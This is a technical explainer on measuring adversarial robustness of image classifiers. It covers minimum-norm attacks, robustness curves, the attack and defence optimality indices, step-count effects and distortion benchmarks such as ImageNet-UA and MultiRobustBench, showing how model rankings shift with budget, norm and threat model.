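Leaderboards of robust classifiers usually rank models by robust accuracy at one perturbation budget in one norm. The same models can rank differently at other budgets or in other norms. To find out whether they do, a tester needs to know the smallest perturbation that makes each model misclassify each image, not just whether a search finds an error within a budget of 8/255.

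### The smallest change that causes an error

Unlike PGD, a minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that causes any error:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\neq y$$

The altered input must also be a valid image. Some of these attacks shrink the region after a success and enlarge it after a failure.

For a linear classifier, a formula can replace the search. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove a two-class version. If a rival's logit is $g$ below the correct one and $w$ is the gradient of the difference between them, the smallest change that closes the gap is

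$$d=\frac{g}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$ under L∞, the Euclidean length of $w$ under L2, and the largest absolute value under L1. In the two-pixel example, fox starts 0.4 below cat and the gradient of the difference is (−3, −2), so the L∞ distance to fox is 0.4/5, or 0.08. The distance to dog is 0.35/3, or about 0.117. A search that tried only dog would return 0.117 and overstate the image's robustness. Any successful attack likewise gives an upper bound on the true distance.

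A test set of $N$ images with distances $d_1,\dots,d_N$ gives robust accuracy at every budget:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d_i>\varepsilon]$$

The function $\rho$ is the robustness curve, and $\rho(0)$ is ordinary accuracy because an image that the model already gets wrong has distance 0. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) defined the curve in terms of errors instead of correct answers, as the adversarial risk for each ε.

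### Curves that cross

Here is an invented example with two models:

| L∞ budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 70% | 62% |
| 4/255 | 40% | 45% |
| 8/255 | 5% | 25% |

Model A is better at a perturbation size of 2/255, but model B is better at 4/255 and 8/255. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at about 3.2/255. A paper that tested only one size could therefore recommend either model, depending on the size.

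Risse and colleagues found that the ranking of four published CIFAR-10 models changed with the size of the perturbation. The models were small networks, each trained for robustness in a different way. The one with ordinary adversarial training had the highest robust accuracy of the four at a perturbation budget of 1/255 (62%) and the lowest at 8/255 (8%). Another network, whose training minimised a robust version of the loss, fell from 57% to 27%.

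Testing at a few more perturbation budgets does not rule out a reversed ranking at other budgets. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution for which one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second. They also checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

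A single test budget can also distort training. Two of the networks, one for digits and one for pictures of clothing, had curves that bent near the budget they were trained for. Risse and colleagues suggest this could be overfitting, because training may push the decision boundary only just past the tested distance.

### The attack frontier

Since every measured distance is an upper bound, a tester can run many attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this with 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the model) per image. The smallest distances give the lowest robustness curve that a given pool of attacks can produce for a given model, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack frontier.

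An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and let $\text{AUREC}_a$ be the area under the curve of attack $a$ from 0 to $\varepsilon_{\min}$. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is

$$\text{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\text{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\text{AUREC}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

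An attack that never succeeds within the range leaves an area of $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ and scores 0, while one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly. Attack X breaks them at distances 1, 3 and 4, and attack Y breaks them at 2, 2 and 5. The frontier takes the smaller distance for each image, giving 1, 2 and 4. Up to a budget of 4, the frontier has an area of 7/3 and each attack has an area of 8/3, so each attack scores (4 − 8/3)/(4 − 7/3), or 80%. Together they score 100%, because each finds a smaller change that the other misses.

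No attack in AttackBench reached 100%. The best average scores on the CIFAR-10 models ranged from 92.9% under L2 to 98.4% under L0. The choice of implementation mattered more than the choice among good attacks. Under L1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version but 26% in another library, which ran five random starts instead of one and used up its queries before trying smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet under L2, a version of APGD that used the DLR loss by default scored 95.9%, while one that used cross-entropy scored 36.2%.

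### Choosing attacks under a query limit

Scionis and colleagues use the AOI to choose a combination of attacks. Their pool has seven search algorithms, including their own minimum-norm version of APGD. The algorithms can start from the original image or, in most cases, from five random points. They can also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, although any misclassification counts as a success.

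The selection is greedy. It starts with no attacks, and at each step it considers giving some attack a larger share of the queries, in units of 100 and up to 1,000 per run. It picks the change with the largest gain in average AOI per added query:

$$\frac{\text{AOI}(\text{after})-\text{AOI}(\text{before})}{\text{queries added}}$$

The process stops when the total runs out or no change helps. It may not find the best combination. However, each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so a tester can begin with 4,000 queries per image and continue to 8,000 or 12,000 without starting over.

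Scionis and colleagues selected the combination using 17 defended models and tested it on 13 others. The table shows the number of those 13 models on which the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve (AOI), 4,000 queries | Whole curve (AOI), 12,000 queries | Usual budget only, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

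The results for whole curves probably overstate the new method's advantage a little. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. This doesn't affect the last column, where the new method's advantage under L2 is still clear. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% robust accuracy and the new combination left 15.5%. Under L∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average, although it used at most 6,691 queries per image. A tester who only needs a score at 8/255 in L∞ therefore has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

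Rankings changed a good deal with the perturbation budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied it under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of these moves reflect small differences, since five of the CIFAR-10 models are within 1.6 points of one another at the usual L2 budget. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose L∞ curves cross above the usual budget, so most of the movement under L∞ probably comes from smaller budgets, where ordinary accuracy has more influence on the order.

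### A ranking without a chosen budget

To rank defences over the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues construct an imaginary best model that has, for each image, the largest distance achieved by any real model in the comparison. This model's curve is the defence frontier. A real model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

The area under a robustness curve has a simple meaning. An image at distance $d_i$ adds 1 to the count at every budget below $d_i$ and nothing after that, so

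$$\int_0^{\infty}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i$$

The DOI is the model's mean distance to an error, divided by the mean distance for the imaginary best model, called the frontier. If one model has distances 1, 2 and 4 on three images and another has 3, 2 and 1, the frontier takes the larger distance on each image and has 3, 2 and 4. The models' DOIs are 7/9 and 6/9.

On real models, DOI can reverse a ranking even when the difference at a single budget is large. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack measured 71.1% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks and 58.9% for one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. The second model's accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows and overtakes the first's at a larger budget. Its DOI is slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

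### Which budgets should count?

The DOI removes the need to choose one budget by weighting all budgets equally, including some that may not matter to anyone. An image with a distance of 4 contributes as much as four images with a distance of 1, but a user who worries only about small changes would prefer the four images.

The result also depends on where the averaging range ends. In the invented example, the average robust accuracy between 0 and 4/255 is 67.5% for model A and about 62% for model B. Between 0 and 8/255, it is 45% for A and about 49% for B. Model A has the higher average if the range ends below about 6.3/255, and B does if it ends above that. The DOI's range ends at the distance of the hardest image on the model that handles it best, a limit that isn't based on any attacker's abilities.

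The data can suggest an upper limit on the perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between images of different classes and found 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a collection of German traffic signs. The midpoint between the closest two signs of different classes is 0.035 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label, so no model can be fully robust on both images at a budget of 0.035, or about 9/255. The corresponding limit for the closest CIFAR-10 pair is about 34/255.

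Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where on the curve a model is robust, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. A tester who knows the likely range of attacks can average over that range alone. If the range is unknown, the curve is more useful than the DOI because it shows where two models swap ranks.

### How much depends on the pool?

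An attack frontier shows only the best results achieved by the attacks in its pool. Scionis and colleagues used a pool of seven algorithms, while Sheatsley and colleagues used 576 attacks. An AOI of 99% means that a combination comes close to the best result in its own pool, which may still be far from the true worst case.

High AOI values are also easy to get when one image is very robust. If the three-image example gains a fourth image that both attacks break at distance 20, attack X's score rises from 80% to 98%, even though it still finds a change of 3 where 2 would be enough. The score rises because the area left by a completely failed attack is now much larger. For this reason, the gaps of a point or less between AutoAttack and the new combinations on many models are hard to interpret.

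DOI divides every model's mean distance by the same number, so adding a defence to the comparison can lower all their DOI scores but can't change the ranking of the models already there. Adding an attack can change that ranking, since it may shorten the distances for one model much more than for another.

The pool contains only attacks that use the model's gradient, and Scionis and colleagues say it does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Such a defence could rank too high and raise the defence frontier for all the others.

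This also limits a shortcut they propose, which is to reject a new model at once if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new model's curve. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might push it below the new model's.

### A longer search at the same ε

The number of search steps can change a ranking even when the norm and ε stay fixed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top. The "budget" in the title is the number of PGD steps. Of the images that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly, 60.1% survived an attack with ten steps and 8.4% survived one with 200. The survival rate for another network, DINO ViT-S/16, fell by only 2.0 points.

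Running 200 steps on every network took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about two for ten steps. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the short attack. They measure how far the attack reduces the correct logit's lead over its closest rival. Let $M$ be the lead before the attack, $L$ the largest reduction that the gradient at the original image predicts, $D_1$ the reduction after one step and $D_k$ the reduction after $k$ steps. The remaining lead, in units of $L$, is then

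$$\frac{M-D_k}{L}=\underbrace{\frac{M}{L}}_{\text{slack}}+\underbrace{\frac{L-D_1}{L}}_{\text{shortfall}}-1-\underbrace{\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}}_{\text{drift}}$$

Only the drift depends on the number of steps. For example, suppose an invented image has a lead of 3 and a predicted reduction of 2. One step reduces the lead by 1.6 and ten steps reduce it by 2.6, so the drift is 0.5 and the image survives with a lead of 0.4. But the later steps added a lot to the first step's reduction, which suggests that a longer search could reduce the lead further.

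Across the 42 networks, the share of images that survived ten steps had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006), while the median drift had a correlation of 0.811. The exact strength of the latter is less certain because many of the networks belong to the same families, and an interval that allows for this runs from 0.42 to 0.95. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points between ten and 200 steps. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the most drift would catch 11 of the 17. Ranking on survival would catch only five, about as many as choosing at random. Testers can therefore use drift to identify models that need a longer search, but they still have to run that search to measure robustness. A risk–compute curve, which plots failures against computing effort, would show such large losses directly.

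### From one norm to another

The formula for linear classifiers explains why a model can be robust in one norm and weak in another. In an invented example, one classifier relies on a single pixel with weight 1 and scores the correct answer 0.3 above the alternative. Its distance to an error is 0.3 in L∞, L2 and L1. A second classifier relies on 100 pixels with weight 0.1 each and scores the correct answer 0.5 above the alternative. Its distances are 0.05 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 5 in L1. The first classifier is therefore six times as robust as the second under L∞, but the second is nearly 17 times as robust as the first under L1.

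The CIFAR-10 models of Scionis and colleagues differ in the same way. The table gives the DOI of the best model under each norm and of the model trained against three norms together.

| Norm of the attacks used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| L1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| L2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| L∞ | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
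| L1, L2 and L∞ | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% |

A different model ranks first under each norm, and each was trained against attacks in that norm. The model that ranks first under L∞ ranks 13th, 14th and 16th of 20 under the other three norms. The model trained against several norms has more even results but ranks only 15th under L∞. The ImageNet rankings agree better across norms. All ten ImageNet models were trained against L∞ attacks, and the same model ranks first under L0, L1 and L2 and third under L∞.

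Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that, for ten leading CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, average robustness over several types of attack was 12.3 points below the L∞ score, and robustness to the worst type was 23.5 points below it. L1 was the weakest norm in every per-norm profile shown in the paper. The direction agrees with the table above, but the size of the drop is not very informative, because Talluri used only one L1 attack and two L2 attacks, all older methods, and stronger searches could widen the gap. The gap also depends on which L1 and L∞ budgets the tester compares. The L∞ winner in the table has 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 in L∞ and 7.8% at the usual L1 budget of 12, a drop of 59 points.

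Union accuracy counts an image as robust only if it survives the attacks in every norm, so it can never exceed the lowest single-norm score. It still requires a budget for each norm. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method, reports union accuracy for two sets of budgets. The first uses 2/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The second raises the L∞ budget to 8/255 and the L2 budget to 1.5 but leaves L1 at 12. A union score for the first set can't be used in place of one for the second.

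A single norm can allow very different kinds of change. An L1 budget of 4 lets an attacker change four colour values by the full range or spread the same total over hundreds. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the L1 budget fixed and limited how much any single value could change. With a limit of 32/255, an attack has to change at least 32 values to use up a budget of 4.

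Standard models were nearly as easy to fool under these limits as without them. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under some limit of 32/255 or less, and the median was 97%. The limit has to apply during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran one L1 attack without a limit and then clipped the result to 16/255, it succeeded on 3.8% of images, compared with about 92% when the limit applied during the search.

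On one ImageNet model, the success rate rose from 63.5% with no limit on perturbation size to 78.75% with a limit of 32/255. The limited region lies inside the unlimited one, so the unlimited search must have missed some errors. Success rates measured relative to a baseline that misses errors can be inflated.

Results were less uniform for models with adversarial training. Against two models trained on L∞ attacks, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every limit tested. This is plausible because their training had prepared them for small changes to many values. A second attack, SLIDE, lost at most 5% of its success under a limit of 4/255 on the ImageNet model. But even without the limit, SLIDE fooled that model on only 6% of images, compared with 21% for APGD, so it had less success to lose.

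## What failures do weather, warping and other distortions reveal?

A norm limits how much pixel values can change, but some changes that nobody would notice alter them a lot. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a sharp edge between black (value 0) and white (value 1) running from top to bottom, and someone shifts the image sideways by a quarter of a pixel. Each black pixel beside the edge now takes a quarter of its colour from its white neighbour, so its values change by 0.25. That is about eight times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, and the shift also exceeds the usual L2 and L1 budgets, so a standard test in any of these norms excludes the shifted image.

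### Searching over snowflakes

To search such changes, a tester writes the distortion as a function $A(x,\delta)$ of the image $x$ and a list of parameters $\delta$, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The region is then

$$S(x)=\{A(x,\delta):\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

PGD works as before, except that it updates the parameters $\delta$ instead of the pixels. $A$ has to be differentiable so that the gradient of the loss can pass back through the image to the parameters. Each step then projects $\delta$ onto an ordinary norm ball, which is easy however much the image has changed.

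Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA from distortions of this kind.

| Distortion | What the search changes |
|---|---|
| Elastic warping | A displacement for every pixel, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together |
| JPEG | The frequency coefficients that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels |
| Fog | The parameters of an algorithm that draws random cloud-like patterns |
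| Snow | The intensity and direction of flakes at random positions |
| Gabor noise | The orientation, bandwidth and other settings of striped patterns laid over the image |

Optimised snow is a much harder test than random snow. Kang and colleagues found that the flakes became fainter during optimisation but caused more errors than heavy random snowfall. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark for a 2023 version of the same paper. In their tests, ResNet-50, a common image network, classified 75.2% of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly, 74.8% with random snow and 3.1% with optimised snow. Optimisation made little difference to their "kaleidoscope" attack, which covers the picture with coloured polygons. Accuracy was 6.3% before optimisation and 4.3% after it.

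Random search finds far fewer failures than gradient search, even with many tries. In a separate comparison, average accuracy across the benchmark's attacks was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% under the gradient search.

The two kinds of test can also rank models in opposite orders. These are average accuracies for four versions of ResNet-50 under the 2023 distortions. AugMix is a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each image.

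| Training | Random distortions | Optimised distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Adversarial training lowers this network's ordinary accuracy by about 20 points, which probably explains most of its poor results under random distortions. The two adversarially trained networks also rank last on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of randomly corrupted photographs. A tester who wants to know how well a camera system works in typical snow should use the random test. The optimised test checks whether some snowfall within the limits would make the system fail.

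### The first ImageNet-UA

A budget of 2 for snow and a budget of 2 for warping have nothing in common, so Kang and colleagues needed a way to compare scores between distortions. Their yardstick is adversarial training accuracy (ATA). For an attack $A$ at budget ε, it is the best accuracy they could reach by training a network against that same attack. The score of a model $M$ under one attack is its Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness:

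$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The six budgets range from one that barely affects a network trained on the attack to one that either defeats that network or confuses people. For snow, the six ATA values are 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5 and 41.2, which add up to 409.1. A hypothetical model with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 20, 10 and 5 has a total of 235, so its UAR is 100 × 235 / 409.1, or about 57. The range of budgets matters because one L2-trained network seemed to resist warping at small budgets but failed at large ones.

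The overall score averages six attacks:

$$\text{mUAR}=\tfrac16\big[\text{UAR}(L_1)+\text{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\text{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\text{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\text{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\text{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big]$$

L∞ and L2 attacks are left out because most defences train on them. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on the other six attacks, so that all six remain unforeseen when a defence is tested.

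They adversarially trained 48 models and tested them against the six attacks above plus L∞ and L2 attacks. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Budgets are in steps of 1/255.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | UAR(L∞) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
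| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Increasing the L∞ training budget from 4 to 32 raised the L∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who looked only at L∞ results would have chosen one of the two largest budgets and missed this drop. Kang and colleagues conclude that at large budgets, the network fits L∞ distortions so closely that it generalises worse to other distortions.

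Lower accuracy on ordinary images can't explain the whole drop. That accuracy fell by 13 points over the same range, and a network that misclassifies more clear photographs will misclassify more snowy ones. But the network trained with an L2 budget of 4,800 is even less accurate on ordinary images, yet its mUAR is 50.5.

Joint training on L∞ and L2 attacks took twice the computation of L2 training but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Networks trained directly on one of the distortions scored above 80 on it, often above 90, so networks could learn to resist each distortion but did not learn to do so from L∞ or L2 training. Without any adversarial training, AugMix raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, and training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

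All these scores are probably too high. Each search ran for 200 steps but targeted only one wrong class, chosen at random, and the ImageNet results of Gowal and colleagues showed how many failures a search can miss this way.

### What the 2023 version changed

Kaufmann and colleagues kept the name ImageNet-UA but replaced most of the benchmark, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

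| | First version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 ImageNet classes | All 1,000 classes |
| Attacks in the score | L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow, Gabor | Elastic, JPEG, snow, Gabor, wood, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel |
| Budgets per attack | Six, combined | Low, medium or high, reported separately |
| Score | mUAR, relative to training on the attack | UA2, plain average accuracy |

The 2023 version has nineteen distortions and counts eighteen as new, including the four introduced in the first version. Eight are used to calculate the score, and the other eleven are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Among the additions, "wood" overlays concentric rings, "glitch" cuts the picture into bars and shifts their colour channels, and "pixel" lowers the resolution block by block. Human raters still recognised most of the altered images.

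At the medium budgets, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 1.6%, the L∞-trained one 10.0% and the L2-trained one 13.9%. The best model was DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, at 27.7%. Newer networks did fairly well even without adversarial training. The largest ConvNeXt-V2 networks scored between 17% and 20%, although every L∞ attack at 4/255 succeeded against them. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness to distortions is separate from robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

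DINOv2's results are a reason to treat that conclusion with some care. The model appeared to keep 15.3% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 4/255, but two of AutoAttack's searches reduced this to zero. The same searches lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy by only five points. The distortion attacks also use PGD, and nobody has run an equivalent of AutoAttack for fog or wood grain. DINOv2's 27.7% may therefore be partly due to a weak search.

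DINOv2's average also hides very uneven results. An L∞-trained vision transformer, another type of image network, has nearly the same UA2 (25.8%). But DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy under the kaleidoscope attack and 14.3% under JPEG, while the transformer keeps 8.1% and 52.6%. An attacker who can choose the distortion would use JPEG or snow against DINOv2 and kaleidoscope polygons against the transformer.

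### Average and worst attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) reports the average and the worst case separately. It covers 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, each tested against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, or 180 attacks in all. The types are L1, L2 and L∞, two kinds of warping, two kinds of JPEG attack, recolouring, and a perceptual attack of the sort described below.

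Their competitiveness ratio (CR) compares a model $h$ with a small network trained on each attack $P$, whose accuracy is $\text{acc}^*(P)$:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=100\times\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

UAR uses a similar baseline but adds up the accuracies before dividing. CR divides first, so an attack that leaves even the specialised network with 20% accuracy counts as much as one that leaves it with 80%.

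The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. A worst-case score of 3.30 means that accuracy was at most 3.3% under some attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and had the lowest ordinary accuracy. Warping was the hardest type of attack to resist. No model scored above 38.48 on these elastic attacks, even when averaged over attack strengths.

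Training choices that improve the average score may not improve the worst case. Dai and colleagues trained more networks and found that adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but changed the worst score little. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst score, because robustness to elastic attacks declined.

The worst-case ratio is still a more lenient measure than union accuracy. If one attack makes the model fail on half of the images and a second makes it fail on the other half, accuracy under the worst attack is 50%, but union accuracy is zero because the model fails on every image under one attack or the other.

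A second measure, the stability constant, asks how abruptly accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Let $s(P)$ be the error rate of the specialised network under attack $P$. Then

$$L_\alpha(h)=\max\frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1)-\text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

where $P_1$ is an attack the defence trained on, $P_2$ is any other attack in the benchmark, and their difficulties differ by at most α, which Dai and colleagues set to 3%. If the specialised network's error is 30% under one attack and 32% under another, and the model's accuracy is 60% and 20%, this pair gives 40/2, or 20. Lower is better.

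The idea is sensible, but the published values are hard to use. They range from 1.75 to 5,823 among the models at the top of the two leaderboards. When two attacks are almost equally difficult, the denominator is tiny, so one such pair can determine the constant. The constant also favours defences trained on fewer attacks, because they have fewer pairs to compare. The model with the value of 1.75 had seen almost none of the benchmark's attacks in training.

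### Regions set by perceived difference

Instead of listing distortions, a tester can try to define one region that contains every change too small for a person to notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a learned distance called LPIPS for this. It runs both images through an image network, collects the activations of every layer, normalises them and joins them into one long vector $\phi$. The distance is

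$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

and the region contains every image within ε of the original. In a study with human viewers, this distance tracked the visibility of changes much better than pixel distance did.

Training against attacks in this region also improved robustness to other attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues tested ImageNet-100 networks on the union of five attacks: L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. Accuracy was 0.5% for the L∞-trained network, 12.3% for the L2-trained network and 32.5% for the perceptually trained network, which had trained on none of the five. The perceptually trained network gave up some robustness to individual attacks. Its accuracy under the L∞ attack was 45.0%, compared with 55.7% for the L∞-trained network.

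Searching this region is much harder than searching a norm ball. An attack can project onto an L∞ ball by clipping each pixel value to its allowed range, and onto an L2 ball by shrinking the change until its length fits. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, point out that common PGD attacks handle only L1, L2 and L∞ because they rely on simple projections like these. A network defines the boundary of an LPIPS region, so the region can be bent or dented, and there is no formula for the nearest point inside it. Searching over a short list of parameters, as for snow, doesn't work either, because no such list generates all the images in the region.

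Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways round this. Perceptual PGD replaces the network $\phi$ with a linear approximation at each step and then projects approximately. The Lagrangian attack charges a penalty for leaving the region and projects only at the end of the attack:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \text{margin}(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

It adjusts λ during the search. If λ is too small, the search goes outside the region, and if λ is too large, it hardly moves towards an error. A faster version for training does not search for a good λ and skips the final projection, so its results can lie outside the region.

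Liang and colleagues instead used a general constrained solver. It tracks the loss and how far the current image exceeds the limits, and it chooses each step by solving a simplified version of the whole problem. It needs gradients almost everywhere but no projection. To make the solver practical, they combined large groups of limits into a single number that must be zero, and they capped the margin loss at 0.01. Any positive margin is already an error, and without the cap the solver kept raising the loss instead of returning to the allowed region.

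The table shows their results on a network that had trained against LPIPS attacks. Success means a wrong answer inside the region.

| Search | Success with cross-entropy | Success with margin loss | Results outside the region (margin loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 25.5% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast Lagrangian | 3.5% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| Lagrangian | 80.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Constrained solver | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

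A tester who used only perceptual PGD would have recorded most of these images as robust, but the solver successfully attacked every one. The solver has no such advantage on norm balls. One L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 72.8% accuracy against the solver, 68.0% against APGD and 67.1% against the two combined.

Unlike PGD, the solver also reports how far its answer is from satisfying the constraints and from a point where small steps stop helping, so a tester can see whether to continue. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran two of AutoAttack's searches past their default stopping point on a sample of images and found that most were still improving when they reached it.

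A region that depends on a network has a further weakness. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), note that adversarial attacks can also fool the learned distances, so an image may count as close while looking quite different. Their alternative, Projected Displacement (PD), uses training images of other classes. From the image $x$, it draws an arrow $u$ of length 1 towards each of a set of such images $\tilde x$. The threat of a change $\delta$ is

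$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

The numerator measures how far the change moves along the arrow, so moving halfway to an image of another class gives a threat of 1. In a two-pixel example, let $x$ be (0.5, 0.5) and let the only image of another class be (0.9, 0.5). Adding 0.1 to the first pixel gives a threat of 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from the first pixel, or changing only the second pixel, gives a threat of 0.

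The threat measure can distinguish between changes that are the same size under a norm. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. Changed saturation had a threat of 0.38, noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, and all three images still showed a rose hip. The fourth change, which replaced the fruit with something else, had a threat of 3.16. Weather fits this pattern less well, since heavy fog and snow tend to get high threat values because they remove much of the picture.

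Each arrow sets one linear limit on the PD region, so the region is convex. Multiplying a change that falls outside it by $\varepsilon/d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)$ brings the change back inside, and an iterative method finds the exact nearest point, so a general solver isn't needed.

Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack under an L∞ budget of 16/255 and projected the images into the PD region only after the attack had finished. One network's robust accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it ahead of another that rose from 5% to 13%. Some of these gains could be real, because shrinking the region can only raise true robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. But projecting afterward may also have weakened the attack. Shirian and colleagues' L1 attack nearly stopped working when they applied a limit after the search instead of during it, and Muthukumar and colleagues say that attacks adapted to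 the region often give lower and more accurate scores. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence of which network is more robust.

### Why these distortions?

Kang and colleagues accept that their list of attacks is not exhaustive. Their choice of fog and wood grain may seem arbitrary, since another group could have picked raindrops and scratched lenses, but they justify it by holding the attacks out of training, like the unseen examples in an ordinary test set. A defence that resists snow and warping without training on either has probably learned something more general than how to resist a list of attacks.

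The comparison with a test set is imperfect. Test examples usually come from the same source as the data the model is meant to handle, so average accuracy on them estimates the model's performance on that data. Kaufmann and colleagues define their goal similarly, as average accuracy over a distribution of attackers, but they give equal weight to eight attacks chosen for variety and effectiveness, and nobody knows how often a real attacker would use any of them.

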